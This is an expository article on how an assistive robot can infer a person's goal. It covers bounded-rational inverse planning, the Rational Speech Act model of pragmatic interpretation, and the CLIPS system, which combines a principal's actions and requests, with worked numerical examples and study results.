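The Boltzmann formula takes a lot of computation. To score one step, the observer needs the best remaining route to every goal after each step the person could have taken. In a Doors, Keys and Gems maze with about 100,000 possible states, that means solving the whole puzzle several times before she has moved.

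In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) avoid most of this work by modeling the person as someone who doesn't solve the puzzle in advance either. She plans a few steps ahead, moves toward whatever looks promising, and plans again when she gets there. How far ahead she plans each time varies at random.

The observer can then plan in instalments too. It starts with several guesses, each a goal and the first few steps of a plan to reach it. When the person moves, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and less to the others. It extends a plan only when she reaches the end of it or departs from it. If a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, the observer drops the unlikely ones and copies the likely ones. It can also occasionally try a goal close to where she now stands, in case it dropped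 that goal too early.

MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* gives the example of watching a friend cook. An observer who sees her make dough can rule out everything except baked goods, then watch whether she reaches for apples or pecans. The observer doesn't need to work out a complete recipe for every dish she might be making.

In Doors, Keys and Gems, the method took 3.3 seconds to start and less than a second per move after that. An observer using the Boltzmann formula took 3,326 seconds to prepare and did no better than chance, because its solver had not finished. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave a second Boltzmann observer an unfair advantage by telling it in advance which states the person would visit. A quarter of the way along the person's path, their method ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the second observer. Three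 quarters of the way along, their method was still at 74%, but the second observer had reached 80%. The early figure would matter more to a helper, although in a cybersecurity puzzle with twenty goals the second observer did better throughout.

Many of the test paths came from the same kind of short-sighted planner that the method assumes, which makes the task easier. The method also did well in a small test with five human players, ranking the right gem first 79% of the time three quarters of the way through their paths.

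### Recovering the goal of a failed attempt

Modeling a person as a short-sighted planner also lets an observer make sense of failure. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues describe a maze in which a player wants the red gem, which is behind more than one locked door. She has one key and should collect two more before unlocking anything. Instead, she uses her key on the first door and gets stuck at the second.

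As soon as she opened the first door, people watching her recognised that she wanted the red gem, though they could see that she would never reach it. An observer using the Boltzmann formula instead assigned the red gem a lower probability. It calculates perfect plans for her, so it accounts for the fact that opening the door puts the red gem permanently out of reach. Under the formula, someone who wanted that gem would hardly ever open the door. The yellow gem became more probable because she could reach it without any keys.

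The short-sighted model gets this right because it evaluates the step as she did. The researchers assume that she judges progress by her distance from the gem and overlooks the doors. If she thinks only a few steps ahead, opening the first door looks like progress towards the red gem but not the other two, so her mistake is evidence that she wants the red one.

Alanqary and colleagues also model slips of the hand, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, and temporary confusion about the goal itself. In a game where players spell words with lettered blocks, one player stacked "cwoer" when she meant "cower". People still favored "cower", as did the model that allowed for such mistakes, while the Boltzmann observer gave "cower" and "power" equal weight until she had corrected the word. Over 16 paths in each game, the full model's estimates correlated with people's at 0.88 and 0.89. These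 figures somewhat overstate the fit, since the researchers fitted every model's parameters separately to each path. The Boltzmann observer also did well on short-sighted plans in the spelling game, where players undid their mistakes within a move or two, because errors that small look much like random noise. The full model is therefore most useful when a mistake is large or permanent.

This case matters most for a robot, because a principal who has just used her only key on the wrong door needs help more than one whose plan is working. A robot that took her failure as a sign that she wanted something else would leave her without help.

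### Goal or mistake?

Once the observer allows for mistakes, it can explain the same behaviour in more than one way. Baker and colleagues open their 2009 paper with a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns and runs back. She may be acting erratically on the way to her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed. Similarly, waiting at the red door without a key wastes the principal's time if she is acting alone, but makes sense if she expects the robot to bring the key.

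The Boltzmann formula contains β and the cost only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. A person who wants gem A and usually picks the lower-cost route therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants to avoid gem A and usually picks the worse way of doing so. No amount of observation can distinguish them. The first explanation is not obviously simpler either, since the two differ only in a pair of minus signs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states the general form of this objection in its title.

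The best practical reply is to watch the person in different situations. In Baker and colleagues' third experiment, people became convinced that an alien meant to go to an out-of-the-way spot when it passed through there from several starting points. In an invented example, the prior probability that a person has an errand at some spot is 5%. She passes through it 80% of the time if she has an errand there and 10% of the time by accident if she doesn't. One visit raises the probability of an errand to 30%, a second to 77% and a third to 96%.

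That works because accidents rarely repeat, but many human errors do. If someone always forgets that the key is in the drawer and walks to the table every morning, the same calculation will make the robot sure that she has a goal there. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the Boltzmann formula but defends it only as a way to account for errors that are not systematic. To recognise a systematic error, an observer has to know in advance what kinds of error people make, as the short-sighted model does for failures to look ahead. The observer must get this knowledge from somewhere other than the behaviour it is trying to explain.

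The objection is logically correct, because inverse planning rests on an assumption that observation alone cannot justify. But it is very safe to assume that people mostly act in favour of what they want, and this rules out the person with the reversed signs, who always acts against what she wants. A habitual detour is harder to interpret, because she might prefer that route or might take it only out of habit. In such cases the robot needs other evidence, such as what she says.

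### Goals that are not on the list

The researchers gave each of these models a list of possible goals to choose from, either three gems or five words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a limitation of their work, noting that people can pursue an endless variety of goals.

If the list of possible goals omits the true one, its share of the probability goes to the others, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. A robot that considers only the four gems will become confident about one of them even if the principal is crossing the room to open a window. A designer can add an option for "something else", but then has to decide how a person with an unknown goal would move.

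*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes building the list of possible goals from what the observer sees. In the spelling game, once a player has put the letter *i* on top of *n*, the program suggests words that contain this pair, such as "pink". It then uses inverse planning to weigh these words, as it would with a list supplied in advance. This removes the need for a complete list and probably resembles what people do, but it depends on good suggestions. If a player puts *i* on *n* only to get both blocks out of the way, the program would suggest the wrong words, and it can't infer the right one until something leads it to suggest that word.

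### People who are not planning

The other shared assumption is that the person is working towards a goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, object that much everyday behaviour is routine. A driver who sees a pedestrian step onto a crossing only needs to know what people do at crossings, not where the pedestrian is going.

A system called ROTE describes a person's behaviour as a short computer program, such as "patrol the edge of the room" or "carry each toy to a chair". A language model reads a record of the person's actions so far and writes many candidate programs that might have produced them. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight the candidates, in principle favouring shorter ones. Each program predicts one action at every moment, but the calculation leaves a small probability for all the others, so a single unexpected move doesn't eliminate a good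 candidate. The weighted programs together predict what the person will do next.

In a grid world with coloured blocks, ROTE predicted people's moves better than the three rival methods, including a form of inverse planning that uses a language model to suggest goals. On average, it was about as accurate as 25 human observers. After watching an agent for twenty steps in one room, it could also predict the agent's behaviour in a different room using only the programs it had already generated, though less accurately.

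The test suited ROTE because the people whose moves it predicted were acting out ten routines that the researchers had written as programs. The experiment therefore shows that code can capture routine behaviour, but not that most behaviour is routine. Human observers still did much better than ROTE on some tasks with a clear purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE and its rivals also used small language models, with at most 16 billion parameters, and stronger models might change the ranking in either direction.

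Jha and colleagues describe a range from automatic to goal-directed behaviour, and suggest that a machine could learn which kind of description suits the task. They don't claim to have replaced inverse planning, and they state that ROTE predicts only actions, not goals or beliefs. That may be enough for a robot that has to stay out of its principal's way, but a robot that has to help her also needs to know her goal. The program "walk to the table, take the red key, go to the red door" may predict her actions perfectly until someone moves the key. The robot couldn't work out from that program that a red key from the drawer would serve her just as well.

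## Working out what a speaker means

When a person's movements fit several goals, a few words from her can narrow them down. A robot learns more from those words if it also considers why she chose them. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed the cooperative principle, that people in a conversation try to contribute what its purpose calls for. He divided it into four maxims that a listener can assume a speaker follows. Under Quantity, she gives as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under Quality, she says only what she believes to be true. Under Relation, she keeps to what is relevant, and under Manner, she speaks clearly and briefly.

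People don't always follow these maxims, but a listener who expects them to can work out things the speaker never said. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) gives the example of a man who says "I hurt my finger". Listeners assume he doesn't mean his thumb, because "thumb" is just as short and would have told them more. If he says "I hurt my toe", they are less sure he doesn't mean his big toe, because "big toe" comes less readily to mind.

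### What an unclear request implies

Saad and colleagues classify an ambiguous request as a breach of the maxim of Manner and an incomplete one as a breach of the maxim of Quantity. In either case, a listener who believes the speaker is cooperating looks for a reading that makes the request sensible.

Suppose the map has three red keys and the principal asks for "the red key". If she had thought the robot needed more detail, she would have given it, so she probably expects the robot to work out from the situation which key she means. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) describes a dinner guest who says "Pass the fish" when there are two fish dishes on the table. The guest could reach the nearer dish without help, so the listener passes the other one.

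An incomplete request is harder to interpret because Quantity supports two opposite inferences. If the principal asks for the red key and doesn't mention a yellow one, she may not need the yellow key, since a cooperative speaker would have mentioned it, or she may need it and think that anyone can see the yellow door. The robot can't determine from the maxims which inference is stronger.

### Three steps of reasoning

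In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this kind of inference into a calculation, the Rational Speech Act model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it in three steps. Below, *s* is the thing the speaker has in mind, *u* is what she says, and ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

A literal listener uses only what the words mean. T(*u*, *s*) is 1 if *u* is true of *s* and 0 if it is not:

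L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × T(*u*, *s*)

The speaker chooses words with that listener in mind. C(*u*) is the cost of saying *u*, and α (alpha) sets how reliably she picks the best option, like β in inverse planning:

S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ e^(α × (ln L₀(*s* | *u*) − C(*u*)))

A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S₁(*u* | *s*)

The speaker's formula captures three of Grice's four maxims. She never says anything false, because the literal listener would then give the right object a probability of zero (Quality). She favours words that make the listener more certain of the right object (Quantity), and she avoids words that take more effort to say (Manner). The basic formula has no term for the fourth maxim, Relation.

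Suppose a blue mug, a blue plate and a green mug stand on a shelf. The principal wants one of them and says one word: "blue", "green", "mug" or "plate". All four words take equal effort to say, α is 1, and the listener starts out considering each object equally likely. After hearing "blue", the literal listener assigns a probability of 0.5 to the blue mug and 0.5 to the blue plate.

With these settings, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that it identifies the right object. If she wants the blue plate, that probability is 1 for "plate" and 0.5 for "blue", so she says "plate" twice as often. The table shows how often she uses each word.

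| She wants | "blue" | "green" | "mug" | "plate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue mug | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue plate | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green mug | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the entries in that column and assigns the mug a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. The mug is more likely because someone who wanted the plate could have said "plate".

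The strength of this inference depends on the settings. The mug's probability is 0.71 with α = 2 and 0.89 with α = 4. If "plate" has a cost of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and the other words have a cost of 0, a speaker who wants the plate says "blue" half the time. The mug's probability then drops back to 0.5, for the same reason that "toe" doesn't rule out the big toe.

As with the gems, a strong prior can outweigh the inference from the speaker's choice of word. If the listener starts out thinking the plate is three times as likely as the blue mug to be what the speaker means, the listener will still think it twice as likely after hearing "blue".

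### Reasoning towards a shared aim

This recursion has the same structure as level-k play. The literal listener is the level-0 player, the speaker is level 1 and the pragmatic listener is level 2. Most papers number the pragmatic listener 1, as in the formula above, but some number it 2. The order of theory of mind is one higher than at the same level in the guessing game, because the level-0 player here has beliefs. For example, the pragmatic listener's thought "She thinks that 'blue' would leave me unsure" is a second-order attribution.

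Franke and Degen describe the exchange as a game in which both players get 1 point if the listener picks the right object and 0 if not. Both want the listener to read the speaker correctly, so neither has a reason to become harder to predict. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player loses when her opponent predicts her.

Suppose each object on the shelf is equally likely to be the one she wants. A careful speaker always picks the most informative word, while a careless one picks any true word at random. A literal listener guesses among the objects that fit the word, and a pragmatic listener takes the likeliest. They succeed this often:

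| | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Careless speaker | 67% | 67% |
| Careful speaker | 83% | 100% |

One step of reasoning by the speaker and one more by the listener are enough for perfect communication here, so deeper reasoning can't improve it. The listener's extra step helps only if the speaker has taken hers. It does no harm if the speaker is careless, whereas a player who reasons too far in the guessing game loses. But it can do harm when a request is incomplete, because a listener who expects too much precision can leave the principal stuck at the yellow door.

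The speaker could in turn reason about the pragmatic listener, and so on. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) defines the model for any depth of this reasoning. In the shelf example with α = 1, adding another speaker and listener raises the probability that "blue" means the mug from 0.60 to 0.64. A second pair raises it to 0.65, and the limit is two thirds. With α = 2, the same additions raise it from 0.71 to 0.87 and then 0.97. More depth makes the listener surer of the same object, whereas in rock-paper-scissors each further step changes the move.

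Deeper reasoning sometimes helps a speaker. Suppose a speaker wants the blue mug and the word "green" is not available. To a literal listener, "blue" and "mug" are equally informative. But "mug" is now the only word for the green mug, so a listener who considers the available words will take "mug" to mean the green one, and the speaker should say "blue". Franke and Degen gave people choices of this kind, using pictures of monsters and robots, and they picked the better word 53% of the time and the other one 45%. That is hardly better than chance, so a robot has little reason to expect this reasoning from a principal.

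### How deep human listeners go

Frank and Goodman's original test may not show that people reason as the model does. The model's predictions correlated with listeners' answers at 0.99, but Sikos and colleagues object that reasoning about the speaker could single out an object in only about 17% of the trials. In most of the others, either the word fitted only one object or reasoning could not determine which object the speaker meant. A model with no pragmatic reasoning might therefore have predicted the answers as well.

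In their own experiments, each volunteer played a single round. In one experiment, some volunteers saw a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, which match the mugs and plate in the shelf example. The instructions asked volunteers to help disarm a bomb, to make them try hard. The model with equal priors predicts that 60% of people will choose the blue boot whether they get the word "blue" or "boot". Of those who got "blue", 61% chose it, but only 37% of those who got "boot" did. Over all the conditions in that experiment, the pragmatic model fitted the data no better than a model of a literal listener who favours whichever object stands out.

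People may need more than one round to see what the game requires. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, Mayn and Demberg (2026) gave 254 people 66 rounds each. Some rounds required an inference. In the harder of these, the objects might be a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle, and the message "red". The listener should choose the red circle, because a speaker who meant the triangle could have sent "triangle". In the easier ones, one of the two red objects was a square, and the speaker had no message for "square". On average, people chose the right object in 72% of the easier rounds and 62% of the harder ones.

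The second figure is an average over people who behaved quite differently, though it is close to the model's 0.6. Mayn and Demberg sorted them into 101 who did well on both kinds of round, 67 who did well mainly on the easier kind, and 86 who did poorly even on those. Franke and Degen's earlier experiment, with 51 listeners, put only about 14% in the deepest-reasoning group, compared with 40% here. Mayn and Demberg suggest that the difference may be due to chance in a small sample, or that the monster and robot pictures led some people to the right answer in the easier rounds without any reasoning, which would have made literal listeners look like intermediate ones.

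Mayn and Demberg also asked people to explain their choices. In the group that reasoned most deeply, 70 of the 89 people whose explanations fitted an expected pattern described the right reasoning for both kinds of round. Another 17 said they had guessed on the harder kind, so probably somewhat fewer than 101 people reasoned this deeply. People who scored higher on tests of theory of mind and logical reasoning did better. Working memory made no detectable difference, so the study does not support the view that memory limits how deeply people reason, at least with three objects on a screen.

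The intermediate group is hard to explain. In theory, a listener could solve the easier rounds by assuming that the speaker picks any true message at random. Such a speaker always sends "red" for the red square but only half the time for the red triangle, so a listener who sees "red" should think the square twice as likely as the triangle. But in an earlier study by Mayn and Demberg, participants who were told that the speaker was a simple program of this kind interpreted its messages literally. People seem to reason about what a speaker means only when they think the speaker is trying to communicate.

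### Speakers do better than listeners

To interpret a person's instructions, a robot needs to know how people choose their words. Sikos and colleagues also tested speakers, who had to name either an object's colour or its shape. When one word was more informative, most speakers chose it: 94% said "mitt" for the blue mitt, and 90% said "green" for the green boot. For the blue boot, where neither word was more informative, 68% said "boot". Franke and Degen likewise estimate that about 84% of speakers choose words for a listener who takes them literally, while 12% pick any true word and 4% reason more deeply.

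These figures show how a listener should have answered. If the three objects are equally likely, the probability that "blue" means the blue boot is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or 84%. For "boot" it is 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.10), or 87%. The blue boot was by far the better choice in both cases, yet only 61% of listeners chose it for "blue" and 37% for "boot".

A robot should be a pragmatic listener, meaning that it should reason one step beyond the typical speaker. Many people don't do this, so a robot that copied human listeners would waste information that speakers provide. This recommendation rests on experiments in which speakers had two true words to choose from and plenty of time, so it may not hold in other conditions.

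### The words she could have used

The robot infers the mug from "blue" by considering what else the principal might have said, and small changes to that list of alternatives can weaken or reverse the inference. If she doesn't know the word "plate", she can only call the plate "blue", and the probability of the mug drops from 0.6 to 0.33. If she can also say "blue mug" or "blue plate" with no extra effort, it drops only to 0.56. Volunteers in these experiments could see the available messages on the screen, but a robot in a kitchen has no such list, and people can describe a mug in countless ways.

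The robot should also consider what the speaker can see. If the green mug is hidden from her, "mug" would be enough to identify the blue one, so she has as much reason to avoid "blue" for the mug as for the plate. The robot should then keep the probability of each at 0.5.

A speaker may also choose a word for reasons other than how informative it is. When colour and shape were equally informative, the speakers tested by Sikos and colleagues chose the shape 70% of the time. Scontras and colleagues discuss extensions of the model for speakers who want to be polite or who don't know all the facts. A robot that ignores these other reasons will read too much into a careless word. If it assumes α = 4, it assigns an 89% probability to "blue" meaning the mug, but with a speaker who picks true words at random it would be wrong half the time.

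### From the object to the goal

A robot that has picked out the blue mug still doesn't know whether the speaker wants to drink from it or put it away. Sometimes it can't even tell whether she wants anything done. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) gives the example "Can you open the window?" If the handle is broken and only the listener knows, the speaker is making a request, and the helpful response is to tell her about the handle. If both know it is broken, and each knows that the other knows, she is probably asking whether the window still opens.

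The formulas also apply to goals if *s* stands for a gem instead of an object. In the earlier example, the near gem needs a red key, the far gem needs both a red and a yellow key, and each gem is equally likely to be the goal. The principal can ask for the red key or for both keys. A literal listener takes "the red key" to mean only that she needs that key, which fits either gem, while a request for both keys fits only the far one.

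With α = 1 and no extra cost for the longer request, someone who wants the far gem asks for the red key alone one time in three. After that request, the far gem has a probability of (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.25. If the extra cost of asking for both keys is 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), she asks for the red key alone two times in three, and the far gem's probability is 0.4, the same as in the earlier calculation with invented likelihoods of 90% and 60%. As the cost rises further, the far gem's probability approaches 0.5, at which point the robot can infer nothing from her not mentioning the yellow key. The cost therefore determines which side of Quantity prevails, saying enough or saying no more than necessary, and the robot has to estimate it from how this person usually talks.

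The calculation is still wrong about requests in one way, because it assumes the speaker picks her words to let the listener know which gem she wants. A person at a locked door wants the keys, and may not care whether the robot knows what they are for. The model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doesn't need this assumption because it treats the speaker's words as a summary of her plan. She also follows that plan as she walks, so her route can help show what she left out.

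## Combining words and actions to infer a goal

A person's route and her request can each fit several goals, even when only one goal fits both. Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), the system that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built for the red-key puzzle, uses both kinds of evidence. It treats the principal's steps and words as products of the same plan, so the robot can weigh them together with Bayes' rule.

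### From a goal to a sentence

CLIPS models how a principal gets from a goal to an action and a sentence. The model starts with a goal. The grid has four gems, each with a prior of 0.25.

For each gem, a planner works out how the principal and the robot should act together to reach it at low cost. The principal in the model is Boltzmann-rational, so this joint plan gives probabilities for her moves instead of one fixed route. The robot doesn't know β, which sets how reliable she is, so it considers 33 values from 1/8 to 32. It also considers four sets of action costs. In all of them, picking up a key costs her 5 and the robot 1. They differ in whether most of her other actions cost 2 instead of 1, and in whether unlocking a door costs the robot 5 instead of 1. Varying the costs lets the robot make sense of a principal who prefers to do more or less than an even share of the work.

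The principal then takes the next step of the plan, and she may also speak. If she does, the model searches the upcoming steps for actions worth mentioning: picking up a key, handing one over and unlocking a door. It randomly chooses up to three of these and combines them into a command, such as "the robot hands me a key, and the key is red".

Because the choice is random, a command can leave out something the principal needs. Suppose the plan for the near gem includes handing over a red key, and the plan for the far gem includes handing over a red key and a yellow one. If only handovers counted and every combination were equally likely, a principal who wanted the far gem would mention the red key alone one time in three. After that request, the probability that the principal wanted the far gem would be (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.25. The Rational Speech Act model gave the same figure with α =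 1.

Finally, a language model estimates how likely the speaker's sentence is, given each command that the plan could have produced. The robot shows the model 18 examples of commands with matching sentences, adds one of the possible commands, and gets the probability of the speaker's exact words. It repeats this for every possible command and combines the results. For example, "Can you pass me the red key?" is likely after a command to hand over a red key, and very unlikely after a command to unlock a blue door.

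The language model evaluates only whether the words fit a command, while the planner accounts for whether the command makes sense on this map. For the grid, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used curie, a small version of GPT-3 that had not been tuned to follow instructions. Tuned models tend to put almost all the probability on a few phrasings, so they poorly estimate how likely the others are.

### One update by hand

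Suppose the principal wants one of three gems, each equally likely at first to be her goal. Gem A lies at the end of an open corridor, and gems B and C each lie behind a red door. She takes a few steps, mostly towards A, and asks for a red key. In this example, with invented figures, she would take these steps with probability 0.6 if she wanted A, 0.3 if she wanted B and 0.1 if she wanted C. She would make this request with probability 0.05 if she wanted A and 0.20 if she wanted either B or C.

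The robot multiplies the two likelihoods for each gem, which gives 0.03, 0.06 and 0.02. It then divides each product by their sum, 0.11, to get the posterior.

| Gem | After her steps alone | After her words alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Her steps alone favour A, and her words alone leave B and C tied. Together they favour B, because the words count heavily against A and the steps separate B from C. (A real sentence would have a far lower probability than 0.20, since there are many ways to phrase a request, but only the ratios between the gems matter.)

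Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that her steps and words are independent evidence once her plan is known. This assumption fails when one mistake affects both. If she wrongly believes that gem A is behind a red door, she will walk towards A and ask for a red key, which is what the robot observed. The robot would then favour B, although she wants A. Such a mistake is unlikely in a puzzle where both players see the whole map, but it could easily happen in a kitchen.

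### Choosing how to help

The robot can help before deciding which gem she wants. For each possible next action, the planner estimates how much effort it would still take to reach each gem. The robot averages these estimates, weighting each by the probability of the gem, and takes the action with the lowest average. In the example, a red key may be useful for both B and C, which together have a probability of 0.73.

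The rule matters most when the best action for the most likely goal would make another possible goal unreachable. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, the principal asks the robot to unlock a red door, and two doors are red. Door 2 gives the quickest route to the blue gem, which is the more likely goal, but opening it makes the green gem unreachable. Door 3 leads to both gems.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the goal is the blue gem with probability two thirds and the green gem with probability one third. If the robot opens door 2, reaching the blue gem carries a penalty of 10, and being cut off from the green gem carries a penalty of 100. If it opens door 3, the penalties are 14 for reaching the blue gem and 12 for the green. The expected penalty is 40 for door 2 and 13.3 for door 3, so the robot opens door 3. It would choose door 2 only if the blue gem were more than about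 96% likely to be the goal.

CLIPS did open door 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with a robot that has the same beliefs but picks one gem at random, in proportion to its probability, and plans for that gem alone. This robot opened door 2 in 66% of cases. Across all the grid problems, its plans were 9% longer on average.

The same rule deals with incomplete requests. In another puzzle, the principal asks for "the red key" but needs two red keys to reach the red gem. Her request fits a plan with two handovers, because she may have mentioned only one. Once the robot considers the red gem likely, it compares ways to reach that gem by the effort they take. None works unless she has both keys, so the robot collects both. It doesn't need to correct her sentence, because it uses the sentence only as evidence about her plan.

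Minimizing expected cost does not prevent mistakes when CLIPS is confident about the wrong goal. In one grid problem, the principal moved inefficiently toward the gem she wanted, so CLIPS confidently inferred the wrong gem and gave the wrong help. The robot that picked a gem at random sometimes got this problem right. When CLIPS could keep updating its beliefs as she moved, it chose the right help in every grid problem, including this one.

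### Why the robot must ignore its own moves

The robot should count the human's past actions as evidence of the goal, but not its own, even though both depend on the goal in the joint plan.

Suppose the principal wants either a gem on an open path, for which she needs no help, or a gem behind a locked door, for which the robot should fetch a key. On any given turn, the robot would stand still with probability 0.8 if she wants the open gem and 0.2 if she wants the locked one. The robot stands still for three turns because it doesn't yet know what to do. If it treats its own inaction as evidence of her goal, the probability that she wants the open gem rises from 0.5 to 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98%. The robot then concludes that she doesn't need help and keeps standing still, which raises the probability further.

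This is an error because the robot chose its own moves, including standing still, without knowing her plan, so they carry no information about her goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues express this with the do-operator, a notation the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. In practice, they remove the probability of the robot's actions from the update and keep the probability of hers. The robot still accounts for what its actions changed. If it has just unlocked a door, it judges her next step on a map where that door is open.

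If both players already know the goal and follow the plan, an outside observer can learn as much about the goal from the robot's moves as from the principal's.

### Planning as one team

Fully explaining the puzzle would require nested reasoning, like that of the speakers and listeners in the Rational Speech Act model. Researchers can describe the puzzle as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, but an exact solution is usually too hard to compute.

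CLIPS avoids the nesting by assuming joint intentionality, an idea that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Malinda Carpenter. On this view, people who cooperate think of themselves as a single group with one goal. The principal works out what the group should do and expects the robot to do its part. The robot infers the group's goal from her actions and words, which takes only first-order reasoning.

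If the person and the robot share a plan, the person has no reason to tell the robot what it is. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to their own model in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. They defend the model as an approximation that takes far less computation, and as a plausible account of how a team member who doesn't yet know the goal might try to infer it.

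That defence is reasonable, but it depends on what the principal expects the robot to do. Suppose she wants the far gem and has never worked with this robot. The yellow key lies next to the robot, but she doubts that the robot will help, so she makes a long detour to get the key herself. Under the joint plan, a person who wanted the far gem would have left that key to the robot. CLIPS would therefore count her detour as evidence against the far gem, when it shows only that she doesn't trust her assistant. The four sets of action costs don't correct this error, because all of them assign the robot a lower cost than her for picking up a key.

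### An observer outside the team

The 2023 model by Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues was a forerunner of CLIPS. It was an outside observer, so it used both players' moves and did not have to help. The researchers made 20 animations of a person and a robot in six mazes, each with a request at the start. They paused each animation at four or five points and asked 120 volunteers which gems the team might be after. Only half of the volunteers saw the requests.

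In one maze, the person can walk straight to the green gem, but the other three are behind a red door and a blue door. She says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The green gem immediately becomes unlikely, because she wouldn't need help to reach it. The red gem also becomes unlikely, because the red door is closer to it. People who saw only the movements did not fully reach the same conclusion until the robot opened the blue door.

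The model's estimates correlated at 0.96 with the judgments of people who saw the requests. This is less impressive than it looks, because a version that ignored the requests still reached 0.87 with the same people. The probabilities given to the right gem show more clearly what the words added:

| | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the request | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
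| People who did not | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model with the request | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The request roughly doubled people's chance of naming the right gem at the start but made almost no difference by the end. The early improvement matters most for an assistant, because it can do little to help once the principal is in front of her gem.

In the earlier model, the speaker mentions every important action in the best plan that she needs from the robot, so the model could not account well for a request that left one out. CLIPS removes this restriction by having the speaker choose at random which actions to mention.

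### How well CLIPS did

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 grid problems and 25 problems in a household simulator. In the grid, the principal took some steps and made one request. The robot then had to infer which gem the principal wanted and choose which keys to pick up or doors to unlock. One hundred people each judged 15 of the grid problems, giving 50 judgments per problem.

The researchers compared CLIPS with versions of it that used only her words or only her actions, with GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images), and with two robots that took the request literally. One chose at random among the objects that matched her words, and the other complied in the quickest way.

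| | Probability given to the true gem | Share of chosen help that was right | Share of the right help that was chosen | Plan length (CLIPS = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| Literal, quickest way | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
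| Literal, random choice | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |

No method could reach 1 in the first column, because in some problems several gems remain possible goals whatever the robot does. In the household problems, which had 6 to 12 possible goals, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. Nobody collected human judgments for these problems.

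CLIPS's lead over people in the first column means little, because the volunteers ticked every gem they considered likely. Someone who ticked two gems was presumably counted as giving each a probability of 0.5, even if they thought one was much more likely. CLIPS's agreement with people is better evidence. Its estimates correlated at 0.93 with people's average judgments about the gem and at 0.96 with those about how to help. A typical volunteer's judgments correlated with those averages at 0.85 and 0.87.

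The 0.31 for actions alone, hardly better than guessing among four gems, doesn't show that actions are poor evidence. The researchers designed some problems so that her first steps would fit several gems, and in the main test every method stopped updating its beliefs after the request. When the version that used only actions could keep watching, the share of its help that was right rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of CLIPS in the main test. In the household problems, its plans were even slightly shorter on average than those of CLIPS under the same conditions, apparently because CLIPS and the simulated principal got stuck in an endless loop in one problem. As with the forerunner, words mainly let the robot help sooner.

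The test probably overstates the disadvantage of taking requests literally. A literal robot did what it was told and then left the principal to finish alone. A real person who needed two keys and got one would ask for the other, but the principal in the grid problems could make only one request.

GPT-4V's mistakes were mostly in reading the map. It referred to labels that were not in the picture and missed which gems were behind which doors. Otherwise, it reasoned sensibly about keys and doors, for example that a person who asks for a red key probably wants something behind a red door. It also saw only the final picture, while people watched the whole animation. Its score of 0.29 is therefore very weak evidence of whether a language model can infer a goal from a request when it knows the layout.

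### What the researchers supplied by hand

CLIPS inferred the goal by checking every candidate on a short list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when there are too many goals, plans and commands to check. They also wrote the rules of both worlds in a formal planning language and decided by hand which actions a speaker would find worth mentioning. To keep the number of commands manageable, they left out some combinations, such as commands with more than two types of action. A robot in a real home would need a list of goals, a set of formal rules, and similar choices about actions and commands before it could interpret a request.

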